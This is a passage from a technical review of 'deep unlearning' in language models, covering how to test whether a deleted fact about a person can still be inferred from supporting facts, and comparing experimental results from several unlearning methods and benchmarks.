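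The benchmark also includes recovery tests, in which the tester tries to get the unlearned model to answer questions it failed. Some tests change how the tester prompts the model or draws answers from it, and others alter the model itself. The recovery rate is the share of the failed questions that the model then answers correctly. Qian and colleagues found that multi-hop questions were often easier to recover than direct ones, so failing a multi-hop question is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

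Most of these questions, like the one about Louis Joseph's continent, use the forgotten fact as a step towards some other answer. Testing for deep unlearning requires questions that ask for the target itself and can be answered by combining its supporting facts, such as "Who is the son of Camila's husband?"

### When the test supplies the answer

A test can't show that a model still has the facts needed to infer the target if the prompt supplies them. For example, if the tester tells an unlearned model that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, then asks who Camila's child is, any competent model can answer "Wyatt", even one that had never heard of the family. An elimination question has the same flaw if it lists three candidates and rules out two.

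Fine-tuning can cause a stronger form of the same problem. If a tester fine-tunes the model on the supporting facts to see whether the target comes back, she restores the deletion set, and the target follows again by the original rules. This result shows that the model can learn, but it doesn't show that the model had remembered the target before the test.

Recovery by training can still be evidence that a model has kept the knowledge, as long as the tested facts can't be inferred from the facts used in training. In a study listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, fine-tuning unlearned models on a set of accessible facts recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The study also suggests that tests on facts taught by fine-tuning may overstate how well unlearning withstands recovery, compared with tests on facts from the original training. If so, good results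 on invented families may not carry over to facts that a model learned from the web.

If the neighbours already know that Xavier is Wyatt's father, a tester can legitimately supply that premise and ask for Camila's child. A correct answer suggests that the model still connects Camila with Xavier or still holds the target. To check that the prompt doesn't give the answer away, the tester can repeat the question with invented names in the same roles. If the model does as well with the invented names, it is drawing on the prompt rather than its memory.

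A tester who counts every refusal as a forgotten fact may conclude that a model has lost both the target and its supports when it still stores all of them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes unlearning algorithms that could lead to this error because they train a model to refuse to generate harmful information. The tester should record refusals separately and ask again in forms that the model does answer.

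### An order of checks

Someone who must decide whether a deletion is complete can run the cheap checks first and stop at the first failure:

1. **Fix the standard before unlearning.** Write down the target, the deletion set, how strong a support must be to count and which premises are already public. Record the original model's answers and confidence, because nobody can measure a change without them.
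2. **Confirm that the changed model still works.** Put unrelated questions to it in the same format. If it always picks one letter or refuses everything, its failures say nothing about forgetting.
3. **Ask for the target.** Use several wordings, other names for the people involved and the reversed relation, with and without answer options. If the model gives the target, the unlearning isn't even superficial.
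4. **Ask for every fact in the deletion set.** A fact that survives means that the training failed, even if the engineer chose the right set.
5. **Search the changed model for supports again.** Compute the closure of everything it affirms, and give a judge all of it together. If the target follows, find the intact support, extend the deletion set and return to the second step.
6. **Ask indirect questions.** Use several kinds and draw several answers to each, without supplying premises that aren't public. Then apply recovery tests, with a control that shows how much the test itself teaches.
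7. **Count the loss.** List the true facts in the deletion set, then add the damage to neighbouring facts and general abilities.

A report on several targets should state how many failed and give the worst result for each check, along with any averages. If 99 people's facts are gone but the model can still infer who Camila's child is, her request has not been met.

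## What happens when only the target fact is unlearned

An engineer can skip the search for supports and put only the target in the forget set. Training rarely changes only the target, so the model will also lose some neighbouring facts, and with luck these will include one from every support. Wu and colleagues tested this approach in October 2024, in the first experiment on deep unlearning.

### Fifty-five targets in an invented network

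The network of invented families has 100 people, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 biographical facts. A child's birth year depends on the mother's, most children are born in the same US state as a parent, and people have jobs that fit their period. The 48 rules concern only family relationships, so the biographical facts can't be used to derive any of the targets, and losing them only harms the model.

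Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on these facts, written as questions and answers, so that the models memorised them. They repeated the data ten times, or 15 for GPT2-XL. They then picked five facts from each of 11 relationships, such as child or father, and tried to unlearn each of the 55 separately, using gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and the "Who's Harry Potter" method.

Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it unlearns, either the number of training steps or a multiplier. Wu and colleagues tried several strengths for each target. They recorded Accuracy, the share of facts outside the closest minimal deletion set that the model kept, at the point where Recall, the share of that set that it lost, was at least 0.8. These are the averages over the 55 targets:

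| Model | Parameters | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method averaged 0.8 or more on both Accuracy and Recall. When Wu and colleagues required a Recall of at least 0.8, gradient ascent on Llama2-7b had the best Accuracy, at 0.77. When they instead required an Accuracy of at least 0.8, the same combination reached an average Recall of 0.75.

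The network has about 690 facts outside a typical deletion set, so an Accuracy of 0.8 means the model lost roughly 140 of them to unlearn one target. At 0.77 it lost about 160. A method that deleted exactly a minimal set of ten facts would have lost none of the 690. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss of Accuracy, so most of the damage came from continuing until the model lost the supporting facts too.

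Accepting these side effects still doesn't guarantee deep unlearning, which requires a Recall of 1. A Recall of 0.8 means that the model has lost the whole of the closest deletion set only when that set has fewer than five facts. The side effects of making every target underivable were therefore probably greater than those in the table.

On the other hand, Wu and colleagues may have missed better stopping points. For gradient ascent on the two Llama models, they tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. If eight steps left Recall just below 0.8, the next test was at 16, though 10 or 11 might have been enough. The figures are also averages, so a method may have done well on some targets and badly on others.

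The very low figures for "Who's Harry Potter" have a different cause. This method affects only the words that the overfitted copy favours, however large the multiplier. Wu and colleagues raised the multiplier to 100 million, and Recall still stopped at a low level. The Accuracy of 0.07 is therefore probably due to the method never reaching the required Recall on most targets, which were then counted as zero. It probably doesn't mean that the model lost 93% of the other facts.

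### Which facts the models lost

Unlearning reduced Accuracy more for family facts than for biographical ones. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, Accuracy at 0.8 Recall was above 0.8 for biographical facts but only about 0.6 for family facts, which means the models lost around 150 family relationships outside the deletion set. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the targets being family facts themselves, which made training against them more likely to affect other family facts.

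Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors did better on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models better capture how facts relate to one another, which helps the unlearning of one fact spread to the facts that support it. Their experiment can't separate this from other explanations, because the four models differ in their original training as well as their size. Gradient ascent and NPO also used twice the learning rate on the two smaller models. A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each training step, which could by itself have caused more damage.

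### Damage without a target

To see why target-only training breaks some supports and misses others, consider one step of gradient ascent. Let θ be the model's weights, η the learning rate and g_k the gradient of the loss on the target k, which is the direction in weight space that increases this loss fastest. The step changes θ to θ + η g_k. For a small step, the loss on any other fact f then changes by about

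η (g_f · g_k)

where g_f is the gradient for f and the dot stands for the inner product. The product is large and positive if the same changes to the weights would damage both facts. That can happen because they share a name, a relation or a form of words. Whether f belongs to a support doesn't enter the formula.

In the six-fact Flores example, the target fact t is that Camila's child is Wyatt. The fact closest to it in wording is c, that Xavier's child is Wyatt, because both are about somebody's child and have the same answer. Training a model not to answer "Wyatt" could easily damage c first. But under the original rules, c is in no minimal deletion set. To keep the model from rederiving t, the engineer also needs to remove e, that Wyatt's mother is Camila, and either b, that his father is Xavier, or both facts about the marriage. If the model loses only t and c, Recall is 0.33 and Accuracy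 is 0.67, and t still follows from e alone.

Accidental losses are unlikely to break every support when the target has several. Suppose that a model loses each family fact with a probability of 40%, roughly the rate for gradient ascent on the Llama models, and that the losses are independent. A support with two facts then breaks 64% of the time. If the target has three such supports with no facts in common, all three break 26% of the time. With five, all break 11% of the time.

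In the experiment, however, the damage probably fell more heavily on facts in the deletion sets than on family facts in general. If a minimal deletion set has ten facts, including the target, and the model has lost the target and loses each of the other nine independently with a probability of 40%, the chance of reaching a Recall of 0.8 on this set is 2.5%. Even with 17 such sets that share only the target, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is about 35%. Gradient ascent reached this Recall at about the same 40% rate of loss. Uneven damage is plausible because the facts that support a target usually concern the same few people.

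An engineer can't rely on this concentration, because without the deletion sets she can't tell when to stop. She would see the model stop giving the target after a few steps, but wouldn't know how many more she needs. Wu and colleagues could pick the point at which Recall reached 0.8 because they had already computed the deletion sets, and an engineer who had those sets could put one of them in the forget set directly.

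Ordinary training on a retain set, which the four methods in this experiment didn't use, would limit the damage. But if the retain set contains everything except the target, this training would also reinforce all the facts from which the target follows. The engineer has to remove the deletion set from the retain set first, so she again needs to know which facts to delete.

### Real-world facts in the 2025 revision

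For the November 2025 revision of their study, Wu and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets. MQuAKE contains real-world facts and was built by other researchers to test knowledge editing with multi-hop questions. It provides cases where the target follows from other facts in a single step. Eval-DU contains invented facts and allows deductions of several steps.

Much as in 2024, the methods either failed to unlearn the target deeply or removed too many unrelated facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that deep unlearning may need algorithms designed for it. Adding MQuAKE partly answers the objection that a model may store briefly taught facts differently from those it learned in its original training. It doesn't show how well the methods work on real-world facts with long chains of deductions, since only the invented data contains such chains.

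### How the model learned the facts

How many related facts a model loses when it unlearns a target also depends on the text from which it learned the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) extended Eval-DU, which by then had 862 facts about 100 people. They fine-tuned models on different texts containing the same facts, then used gradient ascent and task vectors to unlearn 100 randomly chosen facts together.

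They increased the strength of unlearning step by step and compared how fast the model lost the targets and the other facts, relative to what it knew at the start. Their score is the area under the resulting curve. A score of 0.5 means that the targets and the other facts disappear at the same rate, and a higher score means that the model loses the targets faster. The table gives the range over the two methods, each of which they ran with one and with three descriptions of every target:

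| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.62–0.69 | 0.57–0.66 |
| Three wordings for targets, one for other facts | 0.56–0.65 | 0.52–0.60 |
| One wording for targets, three for other facts | 0.62–0.71 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Three wordings for all facts | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Paragraphs that mix several facts | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Paragraphs with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 |

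Facts that the model had seen in several wordings were harder to remove when they were the target and easier to keep when they were not. Unlearning only the target is therefore less likely to prevent rederivation when the supports are well known. If thousands of articles mention a politician's marriage and only one names her child, the model is likely to still know about the marriage after the child's name is removed, and it may be able to combine the marriage with another fact to rederive the name.

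The experiment doesn't establish that the variety of wording caused the differences. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri kept the number of passes over the data the same, so a model given three wordings of each fact was also trained on each fact three times as often. Repeating a single sentence three times might have had a similar effect. Some differences were also small. On Llama2-7B, using three wordings for everything instead of one raised the four scores by 0 to 0.03.

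The effect of mixed paragraphs was larger. A typical one gives a man's birth year, job, wife, children and parents in a few sentences, with several facts in each. When models had learned from such text, unlearning removed the target facts barely faster than everything else. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph restored most of the difference. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the mixed wording ties the facts together during learning, and point to earlier evidence that a model trained on biographies can store all the facts about a person with that person's name. One exception was gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, which still scored 0.58 on question-and-answer data about invented authors after the model had learned from mixed text.

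Most facts about real people come from mixed text, such as encyclopedia articles and news reports. If the result carries over to original training, which Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri leave to future work, removing one fact about a person would tend to remove other facts about them too. This would break more supports by accident, but also cause the sort of broad damage that Wu and colleagues measured in 2024.

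Unlearning the target fact might remove other facts too and still miss those that let the model rederive it. The paragraphs in this study group facts by their subject, so in the Flores family, Camila's paragraph would name her child and husband, and Wyatt's would name his mother and father. Suppose the engineer unlearns the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, and the model loses everything from Camila's paragraph. The model may still retain Wyatt's paragraph, which names Camila as his mother, and the target follows directly from that.

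The same problem arises if the engineer deliberately removes a person's whole paragraph. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri tried this with ten people and found it easier than removing scattered facts from mixed paragraphs, with scores of 0.55 to 0.59 on the two models. They compare it to a person asking to have their entire personal record removed. But Camila's record can be partly rebuilt from those of her relatives.

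These scores measure how cleanly a method separates the target facts from the rest, and a clean separation can make the unlearning shallower. With 100 random targets among 862 facts, a supporting fact has only about a 12% chance of being a target itself. If it isn't a target, the score counts its loss as damage. A method with a perfect score would remove the 100 targets and keep every other fact, including about 88% of the facts that support the targets.

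Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri recommend keeping facts that someone may later want removed separate from the rest of the training text, though they acknowledge that such requests are hard to foresee. An engineer who prepares her own fine-tuning data could at least write one fact per sentence. This would help her remove a deletion set without much other damage. But if she unlearned only the target fact, the model would also be more likely to retain the supporting facts that let it rederive the target.

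## What deleting the supporting facts gains and costs

Adding supporting facts to the forget set means that unlearning targets them directly instead of removing them only by chance, but the model also loses more true facts and its weights change more. Wang and colleagues measured both effects with DUMIC, their minimum-cut method.

### A hundred Harry Potter facts and three forget sets

For each of their two models, Wang and colleagues used the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths as targets. They trained the model on one of three forget sets. The first contained only the targets. The second also contained every supporting fact that DUMIC found, for a total of 616 facts on Qwen3.5-27B and 639 on Gemma4-31B-Base. The third contained the targets and the minimum cut, for a total of 236 facts on Qwen and 232 on Gemma.

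They used gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, and also ran the first two with a retain set as large as the forget set. Each run lasted up to five passes over the data. From each run, they kept the latest model that still answered more than 80 of 100 separate questions correctly, or the model from the best pass if none did.

Each cell below gives UES, the average loss of confidence in the supporting paths, and then Loc, the share of neighbouring facts for which the model's answer stays the same.

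| Model and method | Targets only | All supports found | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.794 / 0.889 | 0.965 / 0.647 | 0.926 / 0.777 |
| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.806 / 0.854 | 0.946 / 0.652 | 0.905 / 0.780 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retain set | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.937 / 0.742 | 0.936 / 0.781 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain set | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
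| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.568 / 0.897 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.700 / 0.900 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.419 / 0.898 | 0.809 / 0.790 | 0.687 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent with retain set | 0.107 / 0.976 | 0.208 / 0.940 | 0.491 / 0.948 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

In all ten comparisons, the cut weakened the supporting paths more than target-only unlearning did. On Qwen, it raised the average UES from 0.76 to 0.92. Deleting all the supports raised it to 0.95 but required 380 more deletions. Of the 30 neighbouring facts sampled for each target, Qwen changed its answer on about three after target-only unlearning, six after the cut and ten after all the supports were deleted.

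The trade-off was sharper on Gemma. With NPO and a retain set, deleting all supports brought UES close to 1 but left only a fifth of the neighbouring answers unchanged. The cut left 84% of them unchanged, with a UES of 0.583. The reference graph contains about 28 supporting paths per target on Gemma, so at that score about 12 could still be fully open. On Qwen, where the UES was 0.926, two or three paths out of 32 could still be open. Wang and colleagues don't report how many targets had no open path left.

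With gradient ascent on Gemma, deleting all supports reduced both Loc and the score on the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks to zero, but the model still scored 0.738 on the MMLU exam, close to the original's 0.760. Wang and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, whereas the reasoning tasks required it to write out its working and a final answer. The model had probably lost the ability to write a usable answer while keeping much of its knowledge. If so, its UES of 1.000 is weak evidence that the supporting facts were gone.

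A larger forget set doesn't always lead to more forgetting. With gradient ascent and a retain set on Gemma, deleting all the supporting facts gave a UES of 0.208, less than half the score for the cut, and reduced the reasoning score from the original 0.814 to 0.106.

### How much the choice of facts contributes

Training on the cut uses more examples than target-only training, as well as different facts. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues repeated the target-only runs on Qwen with the forget set expanded to 236 examples. The average UES rose from 0.76 to 0.84, so slightly more than half of the cut's advantage came from the extra examples. The choice of facts accounts for the remaining increase from 0.84 to 0.92, but it also lowered the average Loc from 0.87 with the expanded target-only set to 0.79 with the cut.

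There is no such control for Gemma, but two of the comparisons happen to involve similar amounts of training. With gradient ascent and NPO, the selected target-only models were trained on 100 facts for two epochs, and the models trained on the cut saw 232 facts for one epoch. The cut still raised UES by 0.14 and 0.13 with no loss in Loc, though reasoning scores fell by three to four points. This is better evidence for the cut than the larger gains in runs where it more than doubled the amount of training.

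The choice of targets probably helped too. If the targets include both "Ron is Ginny's sibling" and "Ron is Bill's sibling", deleting the second removes one way to rederive the first. This would explain why target-only unlearning did so well on Qwen. A person who asks a developer to delete a single fact wouldn't have that advantage.

Well-connected facts may themselves be easier to unlearn. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) asked four models about Harry Potter and US senators, and scored each question by how closely the people and things it named were connected in the source texts. Before unlearning, the models recalled more connected facts more often than less connected ones (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they recalled the more connected facts less often (−0.14 to −0.25). The correlation stayed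 positive after unlearning with the "Who's Harry Potter" method.

These correlations are modest, and being mentioned together isn't the same as supporting a fact. Still, they suggest that the best-connected facts aren't a fair sample for testing gradient ascent.

### More targets and smaller updates

DUMIC's results got worse as Wang and colleagues added targets with fewer supporting paths. On Qwen, the average UES was 0.99 for the top 50 targets, 0.92 for the top 100 and 0.73 for the top 200. The score for gradient ascent fell only from 0.99 to 0.84, but the score for SimNPO fell from 1.00 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found a smaller share of the paths for the additional targets. These targets may also have supported one another less. Either way, the main results, which use 100 targets, are probably better than an engineer should expect for ordinary facts.

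She could reduce the damage by stopping earlier. On Qwen, UES rose mainly in the first two or three passes and then levelled off, while Loc under gradient ascent fell from about 0.92 after the first pass to 0.74 after the fifth. The selection rule kept the fifth pass in every one of these runs because it didn't take Loc into account.

Wang and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, on Qwen:

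| Method | UES, targets only | UES, minimum cut | Loc, minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.109 | 0.789 | 0.730 |
| NPO | −0.168 | 0.337 | 0.914 |
| SimNPO | 0.083 | 0.141 | 0.944 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | −0.643 | 0.548 | 0.911 |
| NPO with retain set | −0.377 | −0.051 | 0.957 |

In three of the five target-only runs, the model became more confident in the supporting paths on average. The cut improved every score, but only gradient ascent came near its result with full training, and its reasoning score fell from 0.900 to 0.622. Choosing the right facts achieves little if the training doesn't remove them. With NPO and a retain set, the paths were slightly stronger after unlearning than before, even though the forget set contained facts chosen to break them.

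The study's four scores don't measure whether the model still states the target fact or derives it when a user asks an indirect question. The study also covers only one fictional world, which may appear in many books, articles and fan pages in the models' training data. Facts about a private person's family may appear in only two or three documents, and the models may store them differently.

The test also shares a weakness with the method it evaluates, because Wang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to help build the reference graph, to search for supporting paths and to prepare the evaluation data. If Gemini misses a type of support, that support may be missing from both the deletion set and the test, and UES won't measure the gap. A different model or a group of human readers could draw up the test paths independently.

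### Three kinds of collateral loss

Suppose that an engineer keeps a model from rederiving Camila's child by deleting, among other facts, that Wyatt's father is Xavier. This can cost the model true knowledge in three ways:

| Loss | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts deleted on purpose | Xavier is Wyatt's father | A better deletion set |
| Facts that depended on them | Xavier's mother is Wyatt's grandmother | A deletion set chosen with its consequences in mind |
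| Unrelated facts and skills damaged by training | Xavier's job, or the ability to reason | Mainly a better update method |

The deliberate deletions are the easiest to count. On both models, the cut limited them to about a quarter of the supporting facts found, a reduction that Loc doesn't measure.

The loss of dependent facts is harder to measure. A model may store the grandmother as a separate fact, which can survive the deletion, or it may have to work out the relationship from the father. An engineer could compute the closure after each candidate deletion and count the true conclusions that disappear, but finding the deletion set that loses the fewest is hard, as with Maria's access to the payroll file.

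On Gemma, the third kind of loss depended heavily on the update method. With the same 639 facts in the forget set, gradient ascent destroyed the model's ability to answer, while SimNPO kept a Loc of 0.790 and a reasoning score of 0.706. SimNPO ran for five passes, compared with one for gradient ascent.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they compared eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama3-8B-Instruct. They used about 353,000 questions at increasing distances from the removed topics. Accuracy fell most near those topics and usually recovered with distance, but some methods caused large losses even on distant topics. When they repeated part of the test on three other models, the pattern for each method barely changed.

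The forget set still has some influence on this damage. With gradient ascent on Gemma, reducing the set from 639 facts to 232 raised Loc from zero to 0.905. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict the damage before unlearning. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each and measured how unlearning each set affected the others. They trained a statistical model to predict the size of the damage relative to the forgetting, using features such as the similarity between the forgotten and affected texts. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their best predictors explained 71% to 82% of the variation in subject areas the predictors had not been trained on.

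An engineer could use a predictor like this to choose between deletion sets of equal size, but would first need to test it on individual facts, because a whole passage contains far more text to compare than a single fact does.

Su and colleagues also found damage far from the target. In one test with gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the unlearned passages, 3.6 points on others from the same subject area and 2.9 points on those from different areas. Loc would not measure the last drop because it covers only facts near the target. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that the side effects of unlearning personal data don't follow explicit relationships such as social networks. A family tree may therefore predict poorly whose facts the model will lose by accident.

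### An update that limits the damage

In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to reduce accidental damage by changing only certain weight matrices in which models appear to store facts. Such a matrix, W, turns a vector representing the text so far, such as "Camila's child is", into another vector that helps determine the next word. Adding a matrix Δ to W changes the output for an input k by Δk.

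Let the columns of K_w be the inputs for the facts to delete, and those of K the inputs that W handles in general. The method looks for the Δ that

maximises ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first expression measures how much the update disturbs the deleted facts, and β limits how much it may disturb everything else. The researchers can't list every input in K, but they can estimate what the formula needs from 100,000 samples of ordinary text.

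They tested the method on up to 332,036 facts and report that it removed knowledge more thoroughly than the alternatives while preserving reasoning reasonably well. But the limit applies to the total disturbance, so a fact that rarely comes up in ordinary text can still be badly disrupted. The method also can't separate facts that begin with the same words. If Camila has another son, Reid, the phrase "Camila's child is" produces the same input for both, so disturbing it for Wyatt also disturbs it for Reid.

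### Keeping the neighbours instead of deleting them

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, take the opposite approach to DUMIC. Their method, neighbourhood-expanded distribution shaping (NEDS), unlearns only the target and trains the model to keep ten related facts, called anchors. It selects the anchors from the part of a knowledge graph around the target, choosing those most similar to it in meaning. Training minimises

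L = L_NPO + λ Σₙ wₙ (−log p(yₙ | xₙ))

L_NPO is the usual NPO loss on the target. For each anchor n, xₙ is a question about it, yₙ is the answer, p is the probability the model gives to that answer, and wₙ is the anchor's weight. The second term grows when the model becomes less likely to answer these questions correctly, so training discourages damage to the anchors. A larger λ strengthens this effect.

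Dahal and colleagues test NEDS on their GONE benchmark, which takes facts from the public databases Wikidata and ConceptNet. They use only direct questions in training and keep rephrased, reversed and multi-hop questions for the test. The forgetting score is roughly the share of the correct answer's words missing from the model's output. Locality is the share present in answers about facts to be kept, which lie more than three links from the target's object. These are the results for Wikidata facts with LoRA training on questions and answers:

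| Model | Version | Direct | Reversed | Multi-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | original | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama-3-8B | NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B | original | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral-7B | NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral-7B | NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

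On Llama, NEDS caused much more forgetting than NPO but had lower locality, meaning the model kept less of its other knowledge. On Mistral, NPO caused almost as much forgetting as NEDS on direct and multi-hop questions and more on reversed ones, but NEDS had better locality. The original Mistral already scored 0.582 for "forgetting" on multi-hop questions, so unlearning accounts for only part of the later scores near 1. NPO raised Llama's locality far above the original model's. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model unrelated facts, so the locality score probably also reflects changes in how it words its answers.

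The anchors are a problem for deep unlearning. In the Flores family, the facts closest to the target include Camila's marriage and Wyatt's paternity. If NEDS picks these as anchors, it trains the model to keep two facts that together imply the target. A person could then combine them to derive the target even if the model failed every multi-hop question, so a perfect score on GONE doesn't show that the unlearning is deep.

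An engineer could combine the two approaches by applying the forgetting part of NEDS to a whole deletion set and choosing anchors that don't help rederive anything in it. Restricting the anchors this way might not weaken NEDS much, since Dahal and colleagues report that it still works with up to 80% of the anchors corrupted, which suggests that it doesn't depend on particular neighbours.

### Where to draw the line between forgetting and keeping

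To protect the right neighbours, an engineer has to decide in advance which facts the model should keep. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* introduces SUITE, a dataset covering four topics, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears. For each topic, it lists 25 facts to forget and 16 tiers of facts to keep, arranged by closeness to the topic.

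For the Challenger disaster, the closest tier includes the year of the shuttle's first flight, and more distant tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Some questions share only a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep ocean trench. Others share only the form of a question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

The researchers compared training on SUITE with training on a simpler version that has only direct questions about the topic, without the closest tier or the questions with shared words or forms. They counted a fact as forgotten only if no version of the question revealed it. With NPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model still revealed 96% of the Challenger facts after training on the simpler version, but only 12% after training on SUITE. Its accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep was about the same, at 41% and 40%.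 With gradient ascent and a retain set, training on SUITE instead of the simpler version reduced the share of facts revealed from 16% to 4% and raised accuracy on the facts to keep from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model.

Not every method benefited from the choice of training data. RMU, which redirects the model's internal representations, left every Challenger fact recoverable by at least one question, whichever data the researchers used.

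The closest tier remained the hardest to protect. The researchers' own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse questions about the topic and otherwise match the original model. After JensUn++ had removed all four topics one after another, accuracy on the closest tier fell from 44% to 39% for the Llama model and from 39% to 29% for a Ministral model.

SUITE separates the facts to forget from the facts to keep by topic, whereas deep unlearning has to separate them based on which facts imply others. A list arranged by topic might therefore keep Wyatt's paternity, because it isn't a fact about Camila, even though a deletion set may have to include it.

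An engineer could still use the tiers after choosing the deletion set, but she would need to build them around every deleted fact, because each has its own close neighbours. For example, deleting Wyatt's paternity puts other facts about Xavier at risk, such as his job and birthplace.

### Whether wider deletion is worth the price

The main objection to deep unlearning is that it removes true and lawful facts about people who never asked for their deletion. If Camila asks a developer to remove her child's name, the developer may also delete the record of Xavier and Wyatt's relationship. This can happen even when anyone can find those facts in a newspaper, in which case deleting them offers little protection.

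Unlearning can also replace true statements with false ones. When the SUITE researchers asked unlearned models about Britney Spears, those trained using gradient ascent with a retain set and those trained using NPO produced false and damaging claims about her. On the Llama model, 84% of the gradient ascent answers on the forgotten topics were gibberish, as were 25% of the NPO answers. A wider deletion set extends the risk of false claims to more people. A model that has unlearned who Wyatt's father is might name another man.

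JensUn++ produced no gibberish in this test because it trains the model to refuse. But refusals have a drawback for deep unlearning. If a model answers most questions about a family but refuses to name Camila's child and Wyatt's father, a user may guess that the two missing facts are connected.

The case against wide deletion is even stronger for hazardous knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, point out that models can reconstruct a removed capability from harmless fragments, so removing it completely would require deleting those fragments too.

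Supporters of wider deletion reply that removing only the target fact gives false assurance. Wang and colleagues call the result "an illusion of forgetting". If a developer tells Camila that the model has forgotten her child, she may stop looking for other ways to protect the child, even though a stranger could still get the name by asking the model two questions. On this view, the narrower deletion preserves more of the model's other knowledge only because it doesn't do what she asked for.

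They can also point out that the loss may be modest. DUMIC deleted fewer than 1.5 supporting facts per target. That figure may be too low for ordinary requests and doesn't include accidental damage, but it is still far less than a person's whole family record.

The argument about false assurance is sound, but it doesn't determine which facts to delete. A developer can avoid misleading Camila by deleting only the target and telling her which premises remain. Deleting more facts can mislead her just as badly if the search missed a path to the target and the developer still presents the deletion as complete. With a UES of 0.583, as in one of the Gemma runs, the developer would not be justified in calling it complete.

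Deleting supporting facts along with the target fact is easiest to justify when they are obscure and mostly concern the person making the request, who can consent to their deletion, and hardest when they are well known or matter to many other people.

DUMIC's confidence-based weights reflect none of this, but an engineer can raise the weight of any fact that other people have a strong interest in keeping. If every cut includes such a fact, the developer has to either delete one or leave the target derivable, and should tell Camila which it chose.
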